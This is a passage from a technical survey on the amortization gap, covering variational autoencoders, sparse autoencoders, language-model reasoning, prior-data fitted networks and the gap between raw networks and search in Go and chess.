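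They call the expected loss from this compromise the conditioning gap. A more flexible family of distributions or a larger encoder does not reduce it, because the formula for $\omega$ assumes no limits on either. They treat it as separate from the amortization gap, but comparing the encoder with a search over all the data would measure the two together.

The practice that causes this gap is common. In six of the seven sequential models in their overview, the encoder was not given something that the true posterior depends on, usually the future observations. To measure the effect, they trained a model to read MNIST digits one row at a time, from the top. The first rows of a 3, an 8, a 9 and a 0 can look alike, so the later rows matter a great deal for inferring the hidden state. The model reached an ELBO of −98.99 nats per image when its encoder was given only the rows so far, and −88.45 when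 it was given the whole image. The decoders were trained separately, so part of the difference comes from the models themselves, but that part is also an effect of the restricted encoder.

The benefit was smaller for traffic speeds near Seattle. The ELBO on test data was −2.97 when the encoder received only the past, −2.78 when it received the whole day, and −2.75 when it received the past plus a short look ahead at the start. Some earlier studies had found almost no benefit from giving encoders the full sequence. Bayer and colleagues suspect that those studies mostly used systems in which the future adds little, such as simulated robots with deterministic movements. The gap vanishes when the missing data add no information about $z$ beyond what the encoder's input already provides.

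### When the architecture is too weak

The clearest proof that architecture limits encoders comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inside of language models. A token's activations at a given layer are the $M$ numbers that represent it there. A common hypothesis is that these activations are a weighted sum of a few "features", each with its own direction, from a collection of $N$ features, where $N$ is much larger than $M$. The task is to work out from the activations which features are present and how strongly.

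Sparse coding runs a separate search for every input, looking for coefficients that reproduce the activations closely while keeping most coefficients at or near zero. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder, usually a very simple one that multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative results to zero. Using one trained function in place of a search still causes a loss, but nobody measures it in nats because the goal is a best list of coefficients rather than a posterior.

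O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder of this kind always has a gap if two or more features can be present at once and there are more features than activations. The proof covers cases where compressed sensing theory guarantees that the coefficients can be recovered from the activations (up to ambiguities of sign), but the encoder still can't compute them.

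A small example with two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows why. There are three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. At most two are present at a time, and their strengths are never negative. The strength of the third feature is therefore $\max(0, -x_1, -x_2)$, which equals 1 at $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The encoder's output for this feature has the form $\max(0, w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$, which equals 1 at all three points only if both weights are zero and $b$ is 1. The output is then 1 everywhere, including at $(1,1)$, where the third feature is absent. A network with one hidden layer of three units can compute the strength exactly.

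O'Neill and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the gap, because a proof that it is not zero does not show how large it is. They used artificial data with 16 features, 8 measurements and 3 features present at a time, and scored each method by the correlation between the recovered coefficients and the true ones. When they trained the encoders directly on the true coefficients, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the simple one, which closed part of the gap. When the methods also had to learn the feature directions, the two encoders scored about the same, and sparse coding was more than 10% better than either.

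O'Neill and colleagues then applied three methods to activations from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The encoder with a hidden layer found features that were easier to interpret. Descriptions written by another language model predicted where these features would be active with a median score of 0.83 out of 1, against about 0.6 for the simple encoder and for the search. But these scores don't measure the amortization gap, because each method learned its own feature directions, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimized the search for this scale. The search reproduced the activations less accurately than either encoder did, though it used fewer features.

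*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also defines sparse autoencoders as amortized solutions to a sparse coding problem. It states that the encoder family must be expressive enough, and the encoder trained well enough, for the gap to be zero.

### When training does not find the function, or it does not generalize

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. In one of Margossian and Blei's simulations, a network with layers of four units could match per-instance optimization, but training from some random starting weights had not converged after 20,000 steps. Optimizing each point separately was much less sensitive to its starting values.

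Rare inputs make this problem worse. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, trained variational autoencoders on word counts from documents, including about 1.1 million Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. For each document in a sample, they computed the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the result of further optimization. On training data, this divergence had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the number of rare words in the document, meaning words that occur in fewer than 5% of the training documents.

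That is a strong correlation, but longer documents also have more rare words. They may also have narrower posteriors, in which case the same error in the mean adds more nats to the gap, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a second experiment also points to rarity. Krishnan and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied the vocabulary size, and per-document optimization during training helped more as the vocabulary included rarer words. Making the encoder deeper did not solve the problem. Their explanation is that the encoder needs many passes through the data to learn what a rare word implies, and meanwhile it sends the decoder something close to random training signals.

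An amortization gap during training can leave the model with a worse decoder, and improving inference later will not repair it. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the deeper Wikipedia model without per-document optimization, it ended up using only about ten of its hidden variables. Even after more than 150 passes through the data, it scored worse on held-out documents than the optimized version did after ten.

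Encoders have more difficulty with documents than with images. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so an encoder has many ways to pick up what it needs. A rare word may be the only clue of its kind in a document.

Encoders can also overfit. *Amortized Inference Regularization* reports an inference gap on MNIST test images of 8.54 nats with a smaller encoder and 11.32 with a larger one. The model's log-likelihood was also 0.5 nats worse with the larger encoder. Cremer and colleagues had found no such harm to the model.

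The paper proposes making the encoder smoother, so that similar images get similar outputs, for example by adding random noise to the encoder's input during training. With enough noise, an encoder of unlimited capacity would output a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, weighted by their distance from the input. This deliberately makes inference worse on the training set. On test images, the noise lowered the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 for a set of silhouettes. For a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, although the model's log-likelihood improved there as well. Smoothing would presumably hurt an encoder that is already too weak.

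### Starting from the encoder and searching on

The obvious repair is to use the encoder's output as the starting point of a search. Krishnan and colleagues did this during training. For each document, their algorithm takes these steps:

1. Run the encoder to get initial parameters $\lambda_0 = \mathrm{enc}(x; \phi)$.
2. Improve them with $K$ steps of ordinary per-instance optimization, which gives $\lambda_K$.
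3. Update the decoder, using the improved parameters $\lambda_K$.
4. Update the encoder, using the ELBO of its own unimproved output.

The second step can correct most of the error made by the clipped encoder of the previous section, which at $x = 6$ output a mean of 1 where the right mean was 3, and lost 4 nats. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten steps the mean is about 2.79 and the loss is below 0.05 nats. Because the search changes $\lambda$ directly, it can reach means that the encoder can't output. For the same reason, refinement can make up for an input that the encoder never received, as long as the ELBO includes it. It can't reduce the approximation gap, because it stays within the same family of distributions.

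On a collection of news articles, 100 such steps at test time lowered the perplexity of a conventionally trained model from 396 to 355. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word in nats, so lower is better.) Including the steps in training as well lowered it to 331. The extra steps take time. On a dataset of film ratings, using 50 steps per user increased training time from eight hours to a day and a half.

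In this algorithm the encoder learns to make a good guess, without regard to the search that follows. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, describe two methods from 2018 that connect the two. Semi-amortized inference, which Yoon Kim and others proposed, trains the encoder on the ELBO after the search, so it learns to provide a good starting point. This requires knowing how a small change in $\lambda_0$ would affect $\lambda_K$. For a single step the answer is

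$$\frac{\partial \lambda_{k+1}}{\partial \lambda_k} = I + \eta H,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the ELBO. With 100 variational parameters $H$ already has 10,000 entries, but the algorithm never needs the whole matrix, only its product with a vector $v$. It can estimate that product from two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda + \epsilon v) - \nabla \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda)}{\epsilon}.$$

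Iterative amortized inference, by Marino, Yue and Mandt, replaces the fixed gradient step with a trained network $g$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = g\left(\lambda_k, \nabla_\lambda \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda_k; x); \phi\right).$$

This is still amortization because the weights of $g$ are the same for all inputs, but the network has learned how to improve an answer. Unlike an ordinary encoder, it also receives feedback on its current guess, because the gradient shows in which direction that guess is wrong for this particular $x$. Each round requires another forward and backward pass through the decoder.

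Shu and colleagues keep the simpler algorithm but train the decoder on a weighted average over the whole sequence of guesses, including the intermediate ones $\lambda_0, \dots, \lambda_{K-1}$ that Krishnan and colleagues discard. This average still gives a valid lower bound on the log evidence.

### A test for the gap, and where it fails

Refinement can also show, with little extra compute, whether an encoder falls short. Margossian and Blei suggest training the encoder until it converges, then running a few steps of per-instance optimization from its output. If the ELBO improves, the encoder was not giving the best variational parameters.

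When per-instance optimization improves on an encoder's output, the improvement alone doesn't show why the encoder fell short. The encoder may be too small, its training may have stopped at a local optimum, or it may lack an input. The saw experiment suggests enlarging the network and its input separately to see which change removes the improvement.

If further optimization doesn't improve the ELBO, there may still be a gap. Margossian and Blei warn that in large problems with many local optima, the search may need many steps before the ELBO rises, so a short test can miss a gap. Suppose a posterior has two narrow peaks far apart, one with 90% of the probability and the other with 10%, and the encoder outputs a bell curve that fits the smaller peak perfectly. Its KL divergence from the posterior is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30 nats. A bell curve fitted to the larger peak would have a divergence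 of only 0.11 nats, so the amortization gap is about 2.2 nats. But every small change to the encoder's output lowers the ELBO, so a gradient search that starts there will stay there.

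## Does a language model have an amortization gap in the exact sense?

An ordinary language model has an amortization gap only relative to some target for its immediate answers, and its design doesn't specify one. The two natural targets are the answers the model gives after reasoning and the correct answers, and they define different gaps. Most people who have compared language models to encoders didn't have to choose a target, because they used "amortized" more loosely.

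### Who makes the comparison, and how strictly

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A direct optimizer works out each answer from scratch, as a chess program does when it searches possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from a dataset of problems and solutions to map new problems directly to solutions. Go programs combine the two by having a trained network propose the moves from which the search starts, much as an encoder's guess can start a per-instance search. By Millidge's definition, nearly all modern machine learning is amortized, including a language model's forward pass. In a footnote, he describes chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

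His distinction is broader than the amortization gap. With unlimited compute, he writes, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would find the Bayes-optimal posterior given its training data. These are different endpoints, so a perfect amortized optimizer could still disagree with a perfect direct one. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder and the search both maximize the same ELBO, and a perfect encoder has no gap. (One commenter also objected that Millidge's formula for direct optimization takes the KL divergence from the joint distribution, where the posterior belongs. The objection is correct but does little damage, since the expression is the negative of the ELBO and has its minimum in the same place.)

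Other commenters questioned whether a forward pass is purely amortized. Millidge argues that a fixed number of layers and the lack of branching make it hard for a network to run a powerful search inside one pass, though he notes that language models can learn to solve linear regression, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. One commenter thought he was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and added that models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search inside a pass. Another replied that learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour. The amortization gap is defined by comparing outputs, so it doesn't depend on who is right. An encoder that ran a small search inside its layers would still have a gap if its output fell short of $q^*$.

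*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) describes training small vision-language models on concise examples so that they answer in few tokens. The paper calls a short correct answer amortized inference, because the deliberation happened during training, and calls test-time compute (the extra computation a model spends on a question when someone asks it) "un-amortized inference". In a footnote, the paper says it isn't using the term in its technical sense: "the analogy is to the direction of the work, not the formalism".

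AI safety researchers have also informally discussed "un-amortization", the idea that training directly on questions and answers teaches a shortcut between them, while reasoning works through every step each time. Colleagues doubted that the word meant more than moving computation from one stage to another. One suggested that written steps help for a simpler reason, because they split a problem into parts that the model can learn separately. Learning to skip many steps at once would be like learning the rules of chess from games that show only every tenth move.

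### The mapping, term by term

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ an answer. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model gives when it has to answer at once. When it may reason first, it writes a chain of thought, or trace, which we call $z$, and then answers. Averaged over all the traces it might write, its probability for an answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

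We can call this the reasoned distribution. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same sum in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and note that it differs from the probability the model gives without thinking. Here $z$ is the route to $y$, the thing to infer, whereas in an autoencoder $z$ was itself the thing to infer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible traces of 1,000 tokens. But sampling gives an estimate. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), for example, draws several traces for each question and combines the probabilities of the resulting answers. Suppose nine traces in ten lead the model to give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and the tenth leads it to give 0.01. The reasoned probability is then 0.892, although no single trace produces that number.

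| | Variational autoencoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | an image | a question, with the instruction to answer at once |
| Encoder | the recognition network | the model itself, run for one pass |
| Output $q$ | a bell curve over hidden variables | probabilities over answers |
| Target | the posterior, which the decoder fixes | the reasoned distribution, or the correct answer |
| Best member $q^*$ | the result of a perfect search on that image | for one-token answers, the target itself |
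| Objective | the ELBO, computable for any guess | usually none at test time |

The approximation gap in the fifth row is zero because the last step of a forward pass can give practically any set of probabilities to a handful of one-token options, such as "yes" and "no". The allowed family therefore contains the target, and any shortfall is all amortization gap. One-token answers are simpler in this respect than the image models, where a bell curve often could not match the posterior.

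Longer answers would have an approximation gap if a network had to produce all their tokens in one pass, each independently of the others. Suppose the reasoned answer is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. Choosing the two words independently can't reproduce this distribution. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) explains that when a family is too small, its best approximation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the direction that variational inference uses, the best approximation puts all the probability on one city. In the other direction, each word keeps its correct frequency, and the network answers "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in both cases. An ordinary language model avoids this loss by choosing the second word in a second pass, with the first word as input, but then the answer no longer comes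 from a single pass.

### Two candidate gaps

If the target is the model's own reasoned distribution, the gap is a KL divergence,

$$G_{\text{self}}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

If the target is the truth, the natural quantity is the gain in the log probability of the correct answer $c$,

$$G_{\text{truth}}(x) = \ln p(c \mid x) - \ln q(c \mid x).$$

Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.2 to 0.9. Then $G_{\text{truth}}$ is $\ln(0.9/0.2)$, or 1.50 nats, and $G_{\text{self}}$ is 1.36 nats, or 1.15 with the two distributions in the reverse order. All three values show a large shortfall in the immediate answer.

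On another question, reasoning lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.1, perhaps because the model reasons its way to a plausible mistake. $G_{\text{truth}}$ is then $\ln(0.1/0.3)$, or −1.10 nats. In variational inference, the gap cannot be negative by definition, so $G_{\text{truth}}$ is only a difference in score between two guesses, either of which may be better. $G_{\text{self}}$ stays positive, at 0.15 nats, but here it penalizes the immediate answer for being closer to the truth.

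$G_{\text{self}}$ is closer to the original amortization gap, because the gaps in the image models were also measured against the trained model's own posterior. However, we can't use it to determine whether reasoning helps.

The two quantities agree on average if the reasoned probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a reasoned probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Over many questions like the first one, the average of $G_{\text{truth}}$ would then be $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or 1.15 nats, which equals the reverse KL divergence. Without calibration, the two can differ widely. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the model's favoured answer from 0.6 to 0.99 on yes-or-no questions where that answer is right 70% of the time. If we sample answers from these probabilities, accuracy rises from 54% to about 70%, but the average of $G_{\text{truth}}$ is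 about −0.76 nats, because the model now gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 on the other 30% of questions. Most tests of language models report accuracy, but a gain in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a gap in nats.

Measuring either quantity also takes many traces per question. In the example with ten traces, a single sampled trace would give a $G_{\text{truth}}$ of either 1.60 or −3.00 nats, depending on which trace was drawn, while the full average gives 1.50. There is also no unique reasoned distribution, because it depends on how many tokens the model may write. $G_{\text{self}}$ therefore has a different value for each budget, such as 100 or 10,000 tokens.

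### Where the comparison strains

We can compute the ELBO for any guess about a new image without knowing the right answer, and per-instance optimization increases that value. A language model usually has no comparable score to increase as it reasons, so no calculation guarantees that another line of reasoning will improve its answer.

Sometimes, though, an objective is available, as when tests check a program or a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. The blog post *Approximate sampling and inference in LLMs* generalizes this by making the target distribution over traces proportional to the model's probability for a trace times a verifier's score. Developers can then approach the same target by changing the weights or by sampling and filtering at run time. If a model is right one time in five, and a perfect verifier selects from ten independent attempts, the chance of a correct answer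 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 0.89. An imperfect verifier also shifts the target, so a search may end up at the answer the verifier scores highest, even if it is wrong.

A commenter on Millidge's essay gives an example that comes closer to the definition. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Rejection sampling generates many answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Both methods optimize the same reward, the first during training and the second at run time. The difference between the highest possible reward on a question and the trained model's average reward can't be negative, just like an amortization gap, though it is measured in units of reward rather than nats.

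A deeper difficulty is that the same amortized network produces every step of the reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the answer at the end of a chain is still the output of one forward pass, and that all the serial work is in the chain. Reasoning is therefore a learned shortcut that the model applies many times, and it may never reach the answer that a real search would find.

Variational inference already accepts learned refinement. In iterative amortized inference, a trained network proposes each improvement to a guess. But that network receives the gradient of the ELBO at every round, while a language model writing a chain of thought has only its own text to work from, unless it can run code or look something up. We should therefore treat the reasoned distribution as an imperfect stand-in for $q^*$. An incomplete search in an image model makes the measured gap too small,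 but a chain of thought might make it too small or too large, because it may move toward the wrong distribution.

Cremer and colleagues could hold the posterior fixed while they changed the encoder, because the two came from separate networks. A language model uses one set of weights for its immediate answers and its reasoning, so training that improves its immediate answers will generally change its reasoning too. A chain of thought is also an odd latent variable, because it does not cause the question it answers, whereas a disease does cause the symptom from which a doctor infers it.

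Shared weights are the lesser of these two problems. *ReGuLaR* (2026) sets up a proper ELBO in which one language model is both encoder and decoder. The main network, with an added output layer, encodes the question and the earlier reasoning states into the next state, and the ordinary output layer decodes these states into text. A developer can also freeze a copy of a model and use the answers it gives after reasoning as the target for a second copy. The direction of causation matters less than it seems to, because $p(y \mid x)$ is a prediction averaged over something unknown, which is a common form of prediction in Bayesian statistics.

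A language model's training target is a more serious obstacle. An encoder learns by maximizing the ELBO, the same quantity that defines its gap. A language model first learns to predict which text follows which. Suppose that 70% of the web pages that answer a certain trick question without any working get it wrong. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 then matches its training target perfectly. If reasoning raises this to 0.9, $G_{\text{truth}}$ is 1.10 nats, but none of that is a failure to approximate the training target. Millidge makes the same point about asking a model for a textbook from the year 2100. Approximating today's text better would bring the model closer to what people today imagine such a book would contain, not to a real one. Even a perfectly consistent predictor of text could give different answers after "Answer:" and after "Let's work this out", because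 different people write those two kinds of text.

Later training changes this picture somewhat. Developers also train models on graded answers, which shifts the target toward correctness. But if the grader only ever sees answers that follow a trace, the training acts on $p$ and affects $q$ only as a side effect, and could even widen the gap between them. To make the term exact, a developer could sample reasoned answers from a frozen copy, delete the traces, and train the second copy to give those answers immediately. The average loss on a question would be

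$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{constant},$$

so training would reduce precisely the distance between the immediate and the reasoned distribution.

### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, a kind of transformer that learns in almost exactly this way. They make predictions from small tables of data in a single forward pass. The designer writes a simulator that generates random prediction tasks, and the simulator defines the prior. In each round of training, the simulator draws a task and produces a dataset from it, and the network has to predict some hidden labels from the rest of the dataset.

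Its target is the posterior predictive distribution, the prediction of someone who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly to the simulator's prior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt,$$

where $D$ is the visible data and $t$ is the unknown task. This has the same form as the reasoned distribution, with the task in place of the trace. The network never sees the target. Müller and colleagues prove that the average loss on the hidden labels equals the average KL divergence of the target from the network's prediction, plus a constant.

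For example, suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The simulator only has to draw biases and toss coins, but a network that minimizes the loss will learn this formula. After three heads in three tosses, the correct probability is 0.8, so a network that outputs 0.7 has an amortization gap of 0.026 nats on this input. We can calculate this gap without knowing how the next toss lands.

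There is practically no approximation gap here. For numerical answers, the network outputs a bar chart, and Müller and colleagues prove that a bar chart with suitable bars can come arbitrarily close to any reasonable density on a bounded range. They first tested the method on Gaussian processes, random curves for which the exact answer can be computed, and the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When they also made some properties of the curves unknown, no exact answer was available, but the network's predictions scored better than those of two standard methods and it was more than 200 times as fast.

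When a network scores better than the reference method, the comparison doesn't show how far the network is from the exact answer. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) therefore built a stronger reference. They took realistic input tables from a current simulator, generated the labels with a small random neural network, and ran 24 MCMC chains for each task. The MCMC reference beat the trained network, but only slightly. The errors were largest for dataset sizes that were rare in training. Networks trained mostly on small tables did worse on large ones, while networks trained equally on all sizes did worse on small ones.

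Hülskamp and colleagues divide the amortization error into three parts, which come from training on a finite number of datasets, imperfect optimization, and the limits of the architecture. They call the last part "approximation error", a term that is easy to confuse with the approximation gap. In the terms of the previous sections, all three parts belong to the amortization gap.

The part of the error that comes from finite data shrank about as fast as theory predicts, roughly in proportion to one over the number of training datasets. Another kind of error was harder to reduce with more data. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of the same network on separate data and counted how often their top predictions differed. Beyond about 10,000 datasets, further data lowered this rate only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Averaging the copies' predictions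 removes some of the error that they don't share. For example, if the correct probability for a coin is 0.8 and two networks output 0.7 and 0.9, their average loss is 0.035 nats, but the average of their predictions is correct. Ensembles of eight copies (four for the largest model) outperformed their average member at every model size. The remaining disagreement was concentrated on a small share of inputs, plausibly those that are rare under the prior. The clipped encoder's loss was similarly small on average but large at $x = 6$.

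Two other papers support this picture. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior itself for several common statistical models. They found the samples similar in quality to those from MCMC or variational inference. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator on problems simple enough for that estimator to be computed.

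A single pass of a transformer can therefore come close to a correct posterior when training aims at that posterior and a simulator supplies unlimited examples. General language models have neither advantage. The simulator-trained networks also show why $G_{\text{truth}}$ is a poor measure of amortization. For use on real data, Hülskamp and colleagues separate amortization error from error due to a prior that doesn't match the real tasks and error due to data that don't determine the answer. A language model's immediate answer can likewise be wrong because of false beliefs or an underspecified question. Reasoning might correct some of those errors too, and the improvement would look exactly like a closing amortization gap.

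### Latent Thought Models

Other researchers have built language models with an explicit latent variable, so these models have their own posterior and ELBO. *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Latent Thought Models, in which a transformer generates text with a set of hidden vectors $z$ as an extra input to every layer. The prior on $z$ is a standard normal. For each training text, the algorithm optimizes a separate mean and variance for $z$, typically in 16 fast gradient steps on the ELBO, and then makes one slow update to the transformer's shared weights. At test time, it runs the fast steps for each new text.

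This is per-instance optimization, as defined earlier, so the models have no encoder and no amortization gap. They still have an approximation gap because the variational family contains only factorized Gaussians, and the optimization may not converge in 16 steps. As with the image models, the decoder adapts to this crude inference during training.

Kong and colleagues also tried an encoder as a baseline. It suffered severe posterior collapse: its output stopped depending on the text and copied the prior. They argue that the encoder tends to copy the prior because it has a fixed number of weights for all texts, while the per-text parameters grow with the dataset. They suggest training an encoder on the results of the search and using it to start later searches, but leave this for future work. Comparing such an encoder with the search would measure a language model's amortization gap in the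 exact sense, in nats.

That gap, however, would concern a hidden summary of a given text rather than the answer to a question. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question-and-answer case in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*. They trained a 0.2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model first optimizes $z$ on the question alone and writes a solution. It then adjusts $z$ to make that solution more probable, writes another, and repeats the process, finally keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. Going from one round to thirty raised accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, from 25.9% to 31.5%.

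Even the one-round version begins with a search for $z$, so the difference of 5.6 points is between less search and more, and is not an amortization gap. The thirty-round version also has thirty solutions to select from. In addition, the objective is likelihood, not correctness. A wrong solution can have a high likelihood, and adjusting $z$ to explain it may entrench the mistake. Kong and colleagues say that likelihood works as a proxy for correctness here because the training solutions were close to expert quality, and that it would work less well with noisier data.

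### Reasoning traces as latent variables

Variational methods can also train ordinary written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues want to maximize the probability that a model reaches a correct answer, summed over all traces. Since the sum is intractable, they use an ELBO with an encoder that proposes traces. The encoder is a second copy of the language model, and it receives the correct answer as a hint. The best possible encoder would output the posterior over traces,

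$$p(z \mid x, c) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, z)}{p(c \mid x)},$$

which favours the traces that tend to lead to the correct answer $c$.

Their training alternates between two steps. First, the current model writes traces without a hint, and the encoder learns to imitate them, with more weight on those that usually end in a correct answer. Then the encoder writes traces with the hint, and the model learns from those. The weights again depend on how often a trace leads to the right answer, but also on how likely the model itself would have been to write it.

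In the earlier example with ten traces, the log probability of the correct answer was $\ln 0.892$, or −0.11. An encoder that did not use the hint and produced traces in their usual proportions would reach an ELBO of $0.9\ln 0.99 + 0.1\ln 0.01$, or −0.47, which is 0.36 nats lower. An encoder that learned to avoid the one bad trace in ten could recover nearly all of that. This shortfall is an amortization gap in the exact sense, because the example has a posterior, an objective and a best member of the family.

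Plain reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers increases $P$, the probability of success, while the variational method increases $\log P$. The gradient of $P$ is $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$, so relative to the variational objective, reinforcement learning gives a question that the model solves 90% of the time nine times the weight of one it solves 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues identify this as a bias toward easier questions in several common training methods, and report that their own method consistently improves results on mathematics, coding and science tests.

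The hint is available only in training. A deployed model has to propose traces from the question alone, so it lacks an input that the posterior depends on. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) deals with a similar problem for traces made of invented tokens instead of words. In the first phase of training, the model proposes the abstract trace with access to a written chain of thought. It then learns by distillation to propose the abstract trace from the question alone.

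All of these methods improve or shorten the model's reasoning, and the gaps they define concern the choice of a trace. The calculation in the example above does not use the immediate answer's probability of 0.2, so the ELBO and the gap of 0.36 nats would be the same if that probability were 0.8.

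## How far do single-pass answers fall short of searched or reasoned ones?

To measure a gap between fast and slow answers, we need to test the same network with and without the extra computation. Board games allow the cleanest comparison because they have an explicit objective (winning) and an explicit search. A program can play the move its network rates highest after one pass, or use that network to guide a search through possible continuations.

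### A network that learns from its own searches

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind (2017) presented as "its own teacher", started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulations that each follow one line of play from the current position. At every step a simulation picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

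$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move. The second term favors moves with high $P$ and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

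Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but the positions after A turn out to be worth 0.1 and those after B 0.3, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses $c = 1.5$. With that value, most of the early simulations go to A, but after 800 simulations the search has reversed the network's preference, with about 160 visits to A and 640 to B.

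The shares of visits, here 0.2 and 0.8, become the training target $\pi$. For each stored position, Silver and colleagues minimize

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights, where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ the network's estimate of it, and $p$ the network's move probabilities. The sum equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ plus a constant. This is the same loss as in the previous section's proposal to train a copy of a language model on reasoned answers with the traces deleted. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.83 nats before training.

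Krishnan and colleagues also started a search from a network's guess, but they trained their encoder on the ELBO of its own unimproved output, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the answer the search improved. The next search then starts from better guesses and usually finds still better moves, so a network can improve for weeks without closing the gap between its guesses and the search's answers.

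### The gap in playing strength

Programs get Elo ratings from their results against one another. Only differences between ratings matter. A program rated $d$ points above its opponent is expected to score a fraction $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$ of the available points, which is about 76% for a lead of 200.

After 40 days of training, the full AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. The raw network, which always played its most probable move without searching, reached 3,055. The Elo formula extrapolates this gap to about one win in 210,000 games against the full program. Yet a single pass of the raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated only 89 points higher, although it combined older networks with a search and ran on 176 graphics processors in this tournament.

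Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar tournament for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The entrants included AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero; Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method; and the researchers' own transformer with 270 million parameters. To train the transformer, they had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from ten million human games. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. This takes about 30 passes per turn, one for each legal move, but the passes can run in parallel, so the serial depth is that of one pass.

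| Player | Elo without search | Elo with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) | 412 |
| Braun's chess network | 1,658 | 3,251 (100,000 simulations) | 1,593 |

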